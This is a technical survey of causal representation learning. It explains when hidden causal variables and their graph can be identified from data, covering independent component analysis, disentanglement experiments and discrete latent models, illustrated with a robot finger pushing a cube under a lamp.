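# Identifying hidden causal variables in machine learning, and the guarantees this gives outside the training distribution

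## Hidden causal variables and what it means to identify them

Causal representation learning is the part of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden quantities that produced the data, and the causal relations among them, from raw data such as pixels or gene readings. Most machine-learning models learn statistical patterns in what a sensor records. But the pixels in a photograph of a table depend on where the objects are and how bright the lamp is, and the camera doesn't store either of these as a number.

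Suppose a camera watches a robot finger push a cube across a table under a lamp. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses a finger and a cube to show that many pixels can change when only one or two underlying quantities do. When the finger moves the cube, the two positions change, and so do many pixels. When the lighting changes, that single quantity can affect every pixel. Can a learner that sees only the images recover the finger position, cube position and lamp brightness, and what would it mean to recover them? If it can, how does that help when conditions change, such as when someone replaces the lamp or greases the table?

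Other kinds of data also have hidden causes. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) describes camera images of a robot arm, where the hidden causes are the joint angles. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes cells in which researchers measure the activity of individual genes, but the causes of interest are biological processes that each involve many genes.

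### The model behind the data

A latent variable is a quantity that shapes the data but that nobody has recorded. The standard way to describe how latent variables $z_1,\dots,z_n$ affect one another is a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable:

$$z_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $z_i$, and $u_i$ is a noise term independent of all the other noise terms. The rule that produces $z_i$ from its parents is its mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and must not contain cycles. In the table scene, the only arrow goes from the finger to the cube, and the lamp is connected to neither.

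Independent noise and an acyclic graph together imply that the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

The causal split for the scene is p(finger) · p(cube | finger) · p(lamp). Other splits, such as p(cube) · p(finger | cube) · p(lamp), are just as correct mathematically, but only in the causal split does each factor match one physical process.

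The learner observes $x = g(z)$, where $z$ is the vector of latent variables and $g$ is a mixing function the learner does not know. Most of the theory assumes that $g$ is smooth, maps different latent settings to different observations, and has a smooth inverse on the observations it can produce. This assumption fails if the cube can disappear completely behind the finger, because some photographs then do not determine where the cube is.

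An intervention is a change to one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. Schölkopf and colleagues define it as fixing the variable at a constant, like bolting the cube to the table. Later papers, including *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* by von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), also let the variable follow a new random distribution, provided that its former causes no longer affect it, as when someone lifts the cube and drops it at random spots. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. On a greased table, for example, the cube still responds to the finger but slides further. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that soft interventions are common in genomics,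 and give RNA interference as an example. Interventions can also happen without an experimenter, as when a lamp dims with age.

Environments are data distributions that share the mixing function and differ in some mechanisms. If environment $e$ changes the mechanisms in a set $I_e$, its latent distribution is

$$p^e(z)=\prod_{i\in I_e} p^e_i(z_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\prod_{j\notin I_e} p_j(z_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j).$$

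Usually the learner gets the data from each environment but not the sets $I_e$.

A new environment may produce familiar values in different proportions, or it may produce values that never occurred before. The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce, so the second case is a shift outside the training support. If every training photograph shows a brightly lit table, the data contain no examples of how $g$ renders a cube by candlelight, and any prediction for that lighting rests on an assumption about $g$.

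To compare predictors across shifts one needs a yardstick. For a predictor $h$ of a target $y$ and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions, the worst-case risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{P}}(h)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{loss}(y,h(x))\big].$$

An out-of-distribution guarantee is a proved bound on error, or a proof of correct prediction, for a stated set of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ that includes some absent from training. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest taking $\mathcal{P}$ to be all the distributions that a given set of interventions on the causal graph can generate. In practice, a learner can only minimise the maximum risk over the environments it has, and they warn that if these do not cover $\mathcal{P}$, the extra error can be arbitrarily large. An invariant predictor, whose relation to the target is the same in every environment considered, is a natural candidate for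 low worst-case risk.

### A definition of identifiability

The learner sees the distribution of $x$ in each environment and never sees $z$. Suppose two models, with mixing functions $g$ and $\hat g$, both satisfy the stated assumptions and both give exactly the same distribution of $x$ in every environment. Each photograph then has two readings, $z=g^{-1}(x)$ and $\hat z=\hat g^{-1}(x)$. The map from the first reading to the second,

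$$T=\hat g^{-1}\circ g,$$

is the transition between the two models. The latent variables are identifiable up to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of maps if every transition that can arise in this way belongs to $\mathcal{A}$. That set is the ambiguity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, work with this kind of definition, and they speak of strong identifiability when $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the identity map, so that each observation has exactly one latent code.

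This definition is weaker than the word "recover" suggests. It compares whole distributions, so it describes what could be determined with infinite data. It also compares only models within a chosen class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that talk of finding the *true* factors presupposes that such factors exist and that the class contains the distribution that generated the data. Identifiable variables also need not be meaningful to a person. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal components, the directions along which a dataset varies most, which are well defined but often hard to interpret.

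Knowing the variables does not determine the arrows between them in the causal graph. Moran and Aragam illustrate this with two dependent variables, whose joint distribution can be written as $p(z_1)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)$ or as $p(z_2)\,p(z_1\mid z_2)$. The first form fits an arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$ and the second fits the reverse, but the data are the same in both cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore aim to identify the graph as well as the variables. They count two solutions as equivalent only if reordering the latent variables and invertibly rescaling each one separately turns one set into the other, and the same reordering turns one graph into the other.

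### How much ambiguity remains

Some ambiguity is harmless and unavoidable. No photograph can reveal whether the finger is "variable one" or whether its position is in inches. Write $z_1$ for finger position and $z_2$ for cube position, with an arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The main kinds of ambiguity in the literature then look like this:

| What stays open | Form of the transition | Instance with finger $z_1$ and cube $z_2$ |
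|---|---|---|
| Order and one-variable rescaling | Each recovered variable is an invertible function of a single true one | $\hat z=(z_2+z_2^3,\ \ 5-2z_1)$ |
| Everything inside a block | The recovered block is an invertible function of the true block and of nothing outside it | $\hat z=(v,\ \ z_2+v^3)$, where $v=z_1+z_2^3$ |
| Affine mixing | $\hat z=Mz+b$ for any invertible matrix $M$ | $\hat z=(z_1+z_2,\ \ z_1-z_2)$ |
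| Mixing with ancestors | Each recovered variable depends on the true one and on variables upstream of it | $\hat z=(z_1,\ \ z_2+z_1^2)$ |

Most theorists aim to recover the hidden variables up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one. Varici and colleagues call this perfect recovery when the graph is recovered too. A stricter version permits only a linear rescaling and a shift of each variable. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) calls the stricter version "affine-identifiability", which is confusing because it excludes the mixing of different variables that an arbitrary matrix $M$ would allow.

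*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) uses the idea of recovering a block to separate an image's content from its style. The recovered content must carry all the information about the true content and nothing else, but each of its coordinates may mix several content variables. In the table scene, finger and cube could form one block, with lamp brightness outside it. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes recovering blocks as weaker "but often more realistic" than recovering each variable. The two are equivalent if every block contains a single variable.

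When interventions are soft, a learned variable can remain mixed with its ancestors. Compare the true cube position $z_2$ with the mixture $z_2+z_1^2$. Greasing the table, a soft intervention, changes how both depend on the finger, so both look like a variable whose mechanism has shifted. Dropping the cube at random spots, a hard intervention, distinguishes them, because the true position becomes independent of the finger while the mixture still depends on it. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) prove that soft interventions do not do as well as hard ones, even though they can approximate hard ones as closely as one likes.

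Whether a variable mixes with all its ancestors or only some depends on how much of the graph can be recovered. Showing the difference takes at least three variables, so suppose the cube strikes a marble, which makes the graph finger → cube → marble. If $z_2+z_1^2$ replaces the cube's position, then working out the push on the marble requires subtracting $z_1^2$ again, which adds an arrow from the finger to the marble. A method that determines the graph exactly can therefore rule out this replacement, but one that determines only which variables are upstream of which cannot, because the finger is upstream of the marble in both graphs. Jin and Syrgkanis accordingly allow a parent to mix into a variable only if it is also a parent of every one of that variable's children. In the chain, the cube's position is recovered without mixing, while the marble may still mix with the cube but not with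 the finger.

Ng and colleagues compare these results with a coarser one, in which a variable can mix with certain neighbours, whether they are its causes or its effects. The recovered finger position can then also depend on the cube, which is an effect of the finger position.

These notions of identification cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Identifying each variable up to rescaling implies recovering any block of variables, as Yao and colleagues explain. But identification up to affine mixing and identification up to mixing with ancestors do not imply each other, because affine mixing is linear but can blend an effect into the estimate of its cause, while mixing with ancestors can be nonlinear but only blends causes into the estimates of their effects.

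How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy say that a task tolerates an ambiguity if its output is the same for every model that fits the data. Predicting a target that is a linear function of $z$ tolerates affine mixing, since the target is also a linear function of $Mz+b$. Planning an action tolerates less ambiguity. Suppose the learner has recovered $(z_1,\ z_2+z_1^2)$ and we want to predict what happens if the finger moves from 0 to 1 while the cube stays still. Holding the second coordinate fixed would move the real cube by −1.

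### The hypothesis: modular mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues set out a research programme in 2021 that starts from a claim about the world, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. This principle is the reason to expect causal variables to help when conditions change. It holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of modules that don't influence one another or carry information about one another. For example, changing how the cube responds to a push doesn't change how the lamp behaves, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the other. The variables themselves can still be strongly dependent even though the mechanisms are independent, as the finger and cube are.

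From this principle they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms and leave the other factors of the causal factorisation unchanged. Their example is a set of weather stations that record altitude and temperature, where altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but air cools with height in much the same way in both, so p(temperature | altitude) should be almost the same in the two countries.

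The reverse factor does not carry over, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose temperature falls by $b$ degrees per kilometre, with noise of variance $r^2$, and altitude has variance $s^2$. The best linear prediction of altitude from temperature has slope

$$-\frac{b\,s^2}{b^2s^2+r^2},$$

which depends on $s^2$. With the invented values $b=6$ and $r=2$, a country whose altitudes have a standard deviation of half a kilometre gives a slope of about −115 metres per degree. If the standard deviation is one kilometre, the slope is −150. The physics of cooling is identical in the two countries, and still a model of altitude given temperature needs refitting.

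If a model's parts match the mechanisms of the world, then in a new environment it should "only need to adapt a few modules", and should need fewer examples to do so. This benefit depends on having suitable variables, which is why identifiability matters. Suppose a model recovers the affine mixture $(z_1+z_2,\ z_1-z_2)$ and the table is then greased. Only one mechanism has changed, but the distributions of both recovered variables generally change, so the advantage of modularity is lost. With the ancestor mixture $(z_1,\ z_2+z_1^2)$, a change in the cube's mechanism still alters only the second factor, and a change in how the finger moves alters only the first. This makes adaptation easier, but it also means that sparse shifts alone will not show that the mixture is wrong.

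All of this is a hypothesis, which Schölkopf and colleagues hedge with "tend to" and "usually". Ng and colleagues object that real environments may change the mechanisms of several latent variables at once. Moving the robot to another room plausibly changes both the lamp and the table, and a different lens changes $g$ itself unless the model includes the lens as a latent variable. The hypothesis is also hard to refute without an independent way to determine the right variables. A shift that is sparse in one set of variables can be dense in another, so someone who finds a dense shift can always blame the choice of variables.

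Sparse shifts reduce the repair a predictor needs but don't eliminate it. A predictor of the cube's position that relies on the finger will fail on a greased table, even if only one mechanism changed, until someone collects data there and refits the part that broke. A guarantee for an unseen distribution also requires an argument about which mechanisms the predictor uses and which ones the shift can change.

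Schölkopf and colleagues also consider training one very large model on data from very many interventions, without identifying causal variables. They grant that larger models and datasets often beat out-of-distribution benchmarks in the short term, but argue that nobody can test in advance whether the training data were diverse enough. If they were not, the worst-case error on an unseen shift may be arbitrarily high. The same risk applies to a causal model whose assumptions fail. They claim only that the causal approach makes its assumptions explicit and that, where those assumptions hold, a learner that uses them should do better than one that ignores them.

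## What a single unlabelled dataset can and cannot determine

Suppose the learner has a very large pile of independent photographs from one environment, with no labels and no time stamps. Whether the pile determines the latent variables depends on what the learner may assume about them and about the mixing function. The easiest case to analyse has a linear mixing function and independent latent variables that each follow a standard normal distribution:

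$$x=Az,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Even here the data leave the latent variables open. Take any orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A standard normal vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so $Qz$ is standard normal too, and

$$x=(AQ^{\top})(Qz).$$

A second model with latent variables $Qz$ and mixing matrix $AQ^{\top}$ therefore produces exactly the same data. The transition between the two models is $Q$, which can be any orthogonal matrix. If $z_1$ is the finger position and $z_2$ the lamp brightness, one choice of $Q$ gives $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Each of these mixes finger position and lamp brightness equally, yet they are independent and standard normal, like $z_1$ and $z_2$.

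*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reaches the same conclusion by counting unknowns. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances. For $n$ observed variables there are about $n^2/2$ covariances, too few to determine the $n^2$ unknown entries of $A$. More photographs only make the estimates of the covariances more precise.

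Statisticians know this problem from factor analysis, a linear latent-variable model with added noise. One remedy that Moran and Aragam describe is to assume that every latent variable has at least two "anchor features", measurements that depend on it alone. This assumption rules out a rotation, which would generally make those measurements depend on several latent variables.

### Two models that disagree about an intervention

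Rotations are not the only problem. Here are two models of a finger and a cube, with independent noise terms of variance one. In model 1 the finger pushes the cube and the sensors read off both positions:

$$Z_1=N_1,\qquad Z_2=Z_1+N_2,\qquad X=Z.$$

In model 2 the latent variables $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent, and the mixing function combines them:

$$X_1=W_1,\qquad X_2=W_1+W_2.$$

If the noise is Gaussian, then in both models $X$ has mean zero, $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. So the two models fit the data equally well.

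Setting the second latent variable to 0 gives $X_2=0$ in model 1, wherever the finger is, and $X_2=X_1$ in model 2. The cube therefore stays fixed in model 1 and moves with the finger in model 2. Setting the *first* latent variable to 0 would not distinguish the models, because both then give $X_1=0$ and leave $X_2$ as pure noise.

The transition from $Z$ to $W$ is $(Z_1,\ Z_2-Z_1)$, which mixes the cube with its ancestor, the finger. Both models build $X$ from two independent noises in the same way, so they give the same distribution of $X$ for every choice of noise, Gaussian or not. Gaussian noise adds further alternatives, including one with the arrow reversed, where $Z_2$ has variance 2 and $Z_1$ is $\tfrac12 Z_2$ plus independent noise of variance $\tfrac12$. The covariances are the same again, but fixing the cube now halves the variance of the finger's position, whereas in model 1 it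 has no effect on the finger.

### Linear independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the assumptions of linear mixing and independent sources but drops the assumption that the sources are Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives an exact statement of the classical theorem, which goes back to Pierre Comon in 1994. Let $x=As$, where $A$ is square and invertible and the components of $s$ (the "sources") are independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. Then any other way of writing $x$ as an invertible linear mixture of independent, non-constant sources uses the same sources, up to their order and a rescaling and shift of each one. If every source is required to have mean 0 and variance 1, only their order and signs remain undetermined.

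Two independent uniform variables fill a square, which we can take to be centred at 0. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the new coordinates dependent, because when one takes its largest value, the other must be 0. A two-dimensional standard normal distribution is round, so it looks the same after any rotation and the data cannot show whether one has occurred.

The short proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues turns this into algebra. Suppose $s$ and $\hat s=Ts$ both have independent components with variance 1, which forces $T$ to be orthogonal. Because the components of $\hat s$ are independent, its log density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Computing that matrix from the densities $p_i$ of the original sources gives

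$$T\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n)\,T^{\top}=\text{a diagonal matrix},\qquad \lambda_i=(\log p_i)''(s_i).$$

The columns of $T$ are therefore eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix. At any point where all the $\lambda_i$ differ, those eigenvectors must lie along the coordinate axes, so $T$ can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. Such a point exists if every source is non-Gaussian, because each $\lambda_i$ then varies with $s_i$. One also exists if a single source is Gaussian, because its $\lambda_i$ is constant and the others vary. But two Gaussian sources with variance 1 both have $\lambda_i=-1$ everywhere, so the equation does not constrain rotations between them. The proof assumes smooth densities, which the general theorem does not require.

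The general theorem is based on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

The linear case does not require full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves identifiability for almost all distributions under weaker conditions, the weakest being pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. The finger and the cube fail even this condition, because the cube's expected position depends on where the finger is.

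What does ICA offer when the latent variables cause one another? Suppose they follow a linear structural causal model $z=Bz+u$, where $B$ holds the causal coefficients and $u$ the independent noises, and suppose $x=Gz$. Then

$$x=G(I-B)^{-1}u.$$

If at most one noise is Gaussian, ICA recovers the noises and the product $M=G(I-B)^{-1}$, up to order and scale. When the sensors record the causal variables themselves, so that $G=I$, this is enough to find the arrows. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain how. In the finger example,

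$$M^{-1}=I-B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the two rows would put a zero on the diagonal, but $I-B$ always has ones there when the graph has no cycles. So only one row order is possible, and the arrow runs from finger to cube. This method is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model.

The argument fails when $G$ is unknown, because any acyclic $B$ fits the data if $G=M(I-B)$. Model 1 takes $G=I$ and model 2 takes $B=0$. Non-Gaussian noise rules out the rotations, but it does nothing to narrow down the causal graph among hidden variables unless the learner knows something about $G$.

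### The nonlinear case

The situation is much worse when the mixing is nonlinear, as it is in a camera. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components. Their 1999 journal paper is the usual reference. Their construction works for any continuous variables, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes it as a nonlinear version of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the procedure that makes vectors perpendicular one at a time.

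1. Replace the first observed variable by its own distribution function, $y_1=P(X_1\le x_1)$. A continuous variable put through its own distribution function is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Define $y_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$. For each fixed $x_1$ this is again a variable put through its own distribution function, so it is uniform. Since it has the same distribution for every $x_1$, it is independent of $X_1$.
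3. Carry on in the same way, conditioning each new variable on all the earlier ones. The result is a set of independent uniform variables from which one can reconstruct $x$.
4. Stretch each $y_i$ separately until it has whatever distribution the true sources have. The false sources now match the true ones in distribution and generate the same data.

The choice to start with $X_1$ in step 1 was arbitrary. In the finger example with Gaussian noise, starting with the finger gives $\Phi(X_1)$ and $\Phi(X_2-X_1)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. These are the latent variables of model 2 on a different scale. Starting with the cube gives $\Phi(X_2/\sqrt2)$ and $\Phi(\sqrt2X_1-X_2/\sqrt2)$, which are also independent. The learner could also start with any smooth function of both positions.

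Non-Gaussian noise no longer helps when the mixing can be nonlinear. It helps in the linear case because, if the starting variable is a mixture of both sources, no nonzero *linear* combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is independent of it. The conditional distribution function is nonlinear and removes the remaining dependence. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out an absurd consequence: if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable, such as a single pixel in a camera image, can be taken as one of the sources.

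Causal representation learning faces an additional difficulty because, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) observes, the construction yields independent components even when the true sources are dependent. A method that searches for independent coordinates will therefore find some in the photographs of the finger and the cube, although the real positions are strongly dependent. Finding them is no evidence that the true causes are independent. A learner needs either limits on the mixing function or further information, such as labels or the order of the frames in a video.

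### Disentanglement: a theorem and 12,000 models

In the late 2010s many machine-learning researchers nonetheless tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images. In such a representation, each coordinate responds to just one factor, such as colour or position. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution, usually the standard normal. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested this approach with theory and experiments in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

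Their theorem covers any vector $z$ of two or more independent latent variables with a density. Infinitely many invertible maps $f$ leave the distribution of $z$ unchanged, but make every coordinate of $f(z)$ change with every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere. The proof again uses a rotation. The map first applies each latent variable's own distribution function, which makes the variable uniform, and then $\Phi^{-1}$, which makes it normal. It then rotates the resulting vector with a matrix that has no zero entries and undoes the first two steps.

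Two independent latent variables that are uniform between 0 and 1 can be replaced by a different pair with the same distribution. The replacement converts each variable to a standard Gaussian using the inverse Gaussian CDF, applies the matrix that sends $(a,b)$ to $(a+b,\ a-b)/\sqrt2$, and converts the results back using the CDF. The point $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ stays where it is, while $(0.9,\ 0.5)$ goes to about $(0.82,\ 0.82)$, so changing only the first true variable changes both of the false ones. Applying the matrix directly to the uniform variables would make them dependent, because it would rotate the square they fill. But once nonlinear maps are allowed, any set of independent continuous variables is as ambiguous as a Gaussian one.

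The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible generative model. A method might still work on actual images if its built-in assumptions fit them, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven image sets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per combination, for a total of more than 12,000 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

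The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Such variation between seeds is to be expected if the training objective cannot distinguish between entangled and disentangled solutions, though difficult optimisation could also cause it.

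The experimenters also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. They chose settings on one image set, where the true factors were known, and applied them to another. These settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 59.3% of trials when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and in 54.9% when it changed. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

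Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable link between higher scores and learning later tasks from fewer examples. They are cautious about this result because their models did not reliably disentangle anything. The image sets were small and toy-like, and the methods are now old, but the theorem still applies to any newer method that relies only on independent continuous latent variables and an unrestricted mixing function.

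### Discrete latent variables

The constructions so far all bend or rotate a continuous space. Suppose instead that the finger is either extended or retracted, the cube near or far, and the lamp on or off. This gives eight latent states, which can be mapped one-to-one onto themselves in only $8!=40{,}320$ ways. That still leaves far too many possibilities, and a learner could also merge two binary variables into one with four values.

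Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, remove this ambiguity with a measurement graph, which has an arrow from each latent variable to the measurements it affects. Measurements do not affect each other or the latent variables. The causal graph among the latent variables can be anything without cycles, and the learner need not know how many there are or how many values each can take. The main assumptions are these:

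- Every combination of latent values has positive probability.
- For any group of measurements, different settings of the latent variables that affect it produce different distributions.
- No latent variable affects only measurements that some other latent variable also affects (the "subset condition").
- Nobody could split a latent variable into two, with different sets of affected measurements, and still have a valid model of the data.

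The learner must also be able to split the distribution of any group of measurements into its components, one for each setting of the relevant latent variables. Kivva and colleagues call this ability a mixture oracle. Such an oracle exists, for example, if the components are Gaussian or far enough apart. Under these assumptions, the data determine the measurement graph and the joint distribution of the latent variables, except for the order of the variables and the names of their values.

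The reconstruction starts by counting components. Say there are three sensors: $X_1$ responds to finger and cube, $X_2$ to finger and lamp, and $X_3$ to cube and lamp. Each sensor alone shows four components, and any two together show eight. The numbers of values multiply, so their logarithms add, and the causes that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must contribute

$$\log 4+\log 4-\log 8=\log 2,$$

which is exactly one binary variable. The same holds for the other two pairs. Extending the calculation to all three sensors gives $3\log4-3\log8+\log8=0$, so no latent variable affects all of them. That settles the measurement graph.

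Next, the learner has to match the eight components to latent states. If two components have the same distribution for $X_3$, they must differ only in the finger, the one latent variable that does not affect $X_3$. Repeating this for the other sensors arranges the components in a two-by-two-by-two grid, and their weights are the joint probabilities of finger, cube and lamp.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Kivva and colleagues give an example with two measurements and three components, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. One latent variable with three values fits these data. So do two independent coin flips, where the second affects the data only if the first comes up 1, and two dependent binary variables, where the second can be 1 only if the first is. Only the three-valued variable satisfies the assumptions. But the dependent pair suits a cube that never moves unless the finger pushes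 it, since "moved without a push" has probability zero. The theorem does not cover strict rules of this kind, which are common in physical systems.

In 600 simulations with 10,000 or 15,000 samples each, Kivva and colleagues recovered graphs of 3 to 25 edges with an average error between 0 and 1.33 edges, depending on the size of the problem. The worst run had an error of 6 edges. All the data came from models with discrete latent variables and Gaussian components, as the method assumes, so the simulations test the algorithm but not those assumptions.

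The mixture oracle is a serious restriction when the measurements are discrete. A mixture of several yes/no distributions is another yes/no distribution, so the answers to a single exam question don't determine how many components were mixed. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) does not need this oracle. Its main theorem covers $K$ binary latent variables, with $K$ known in advance. The measurements must be independent given the latent variables, and each must follow a known type of distribution, which may be continuous, a count or binary. Every latent state must again have positive probability, and the subset condition must hold.

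They add two requirements. First, a measurement's predictor, the quantity that sets its distribution, must be higher when all of its latent causes are "on" than when at least one is "off". Second, the measurements must include two separate groups of $K$ such that, within each group, every latent variable can be matched to a different measurement that it affects. Every latent variable must also affect at least one measurement outside both groups. This takes at least $2K+1$ measurements, or seven for finger, cube and lamp, whereas three were enough with the oracle.

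The data then determine the measurement graph, the strength of its effects and the joint distribution of the latent variables, up to the order of the latent variables. This result is generic, meaning that it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Zhang and colleagues prove it by narrowing the ambiguity in stages. A tensor argument leaves only permutations of the latent states, of which there are 40,320 when $K=3$. The subset condition reduces these to the 48 that reorder the variables or swap "on" and "off". The on/off requirement rules out the swaps, leaving 6 reorderings. Unlike continuous latent variables, on/off variables have no scale left to choose. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to educational test data and synthetic images, and report that the latent variables it found correspond to concepts from those domains.

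In both papers, the data determine the causal graph among the latent variables only in part. Both papers assume faithfulness, meaning that the latent variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. The joint distribution then fixes the graph up to Markov equivalence, so graphs that imply the same independences remain indistinguishable. Kivva and colleagues note that other assumptions can replace faithfulness. If the finger and the tilt of the table are independent and both move the cube, the data determine both arrows. If the finger moves the cube and the cube moves a marble, the data show that the cube is in the middle, but the arrows could both point the other way, or both point outwards from the cube. With only a finger and a cube, no number of photographs determines the direction of the arrow.

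## The requirements on a general theory and the common form of its proofs

A single set of photographs usually does not determine the latent variables, and often does not determine the causal arrows between them either. Dozens of theorems show that more can be identified with labels, time order, paired images or several environments, but each has its own assumptions and proof. No paper states all the requirements on a general theory. The list below combines requirements from several papers and adds two, on necessary conditions and testable assumptions, that none of them states explicitly.

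1. A stated model class. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, define identifiability as a relation between three things: the class of models under consideration, the ambiguity one accepts, and the particular model that generated the data.
2. An ambiguity fine enough for the intended use. Li and colleagues ask that each learned variable or block keep a causal meaning and still make sense under interventions.
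3. Sufficient conditions and, where possible, necessary ones. A sufficient condition shows when recovery works, but only a necessary one shows when more data of the same kind won't help.
4. The graph as well as the variables. In the first version of their paper on invariance, Yao and colleagues call learning the graph "essential for generalizing to unseen interventions".
5. A statement about unseen distributions. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, warn that two models can agree under every observed condition and disagree under a new one.
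6. Stability when the fit is only approximate. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, note that nearly all identifiability results assume infinite samples. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) treats estimation from finite, noisy samples as a separate problem, and takes the graph and the intervention targets as known.
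7. Assumptions that data can contradict. Many theorems require "sufficient variability" between environments without saying how to measure it. *TRACE* (2026) replaces one such condition with a concrete one, that the differences between the environments' parameter matrices be linearly independent. A researcher can at least compute this for estimated matrices.

The requirement about intended use is strict. Xi and Bloem-Reddy imagine two labs whose models differ but fit the data equally well. Each lab sets its latent variables to the same value $c$ and generates an observation. The two observations generally differ, because $c$ has no meaning outside the model. This can happen even if only the scale is undetermined, since "put the cube at 3" may mean 3 inches in one lab and 3 centimetres in the other. But the result of an independence test doesn't depend on the scale. Recovery up to order and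 rescaling is therefore enough for many methods of finding the arrows in a causal graph, but not for following a numerical instruction, unless somebody calibrates the scale.

### Two tests for a transition

Many identifiability proofs share one argument, which Xi and Bloem-Reddy put in general form. Suppose a model with mixing function $g$ and latent distribution $p$ produces the same data as a model with $\hat g$ and $\hat p$. Applying $\hat g^{-1}$ to the shared data shows that the transition $T=\hat g^{-1}\circ g$ carries $p$ to $\hat p$, meaning that $T(z)$ has distribution $\hat p$ whenever $z$ has distribution $p$. Conversely, if $T$ carries $p$ to $\hat p$, the two models produce the same data, because $\hat g(T(z))=g(z)$.

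A transition between two models of the same class therefore has to pass two tests. Write $\mathcal G$ for the class of mixing functions, $\mathcal L$ for the class of latent distributions, and $T_\#p$ for the distribution of $T(z)$ when $z$ follows $p$. The transitions that a change of mixing function can absorb are

$$\mathcal T(\mathcal G)=\{\hat g^{-1}\circ g:\ g,\hat g\in\mathcal G\},$$

and those that a change of latent distribution can absorb are

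$$\mathcal T(\mathcal L)=\{T:\ T_\#p\in\mathcal L\ \text{for some}\ p\in\mathcal L\}.$$

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the ambiguity of the model class equals $\mathcal T(\mathcal G)\cap\mathcal T(\mathcal L)$. The latent variables are therefore identifiable up to harmless changes if and only if this intersection contains only harmless changes. The equality requires that any mixing function in $\mathcal G$ can be combined with any latent distribution in $\mathcal L$.

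The theorem has two assumptions. First, every mixing function must be one-to-one, and all of them must be able to produce the same set of observations. Second, any measurement noise must be of a known kind that doesn't hide differences between models, so two models give the same distribution of observations with the noise exactly when they do without it. This excludes most cases with discrete observations.

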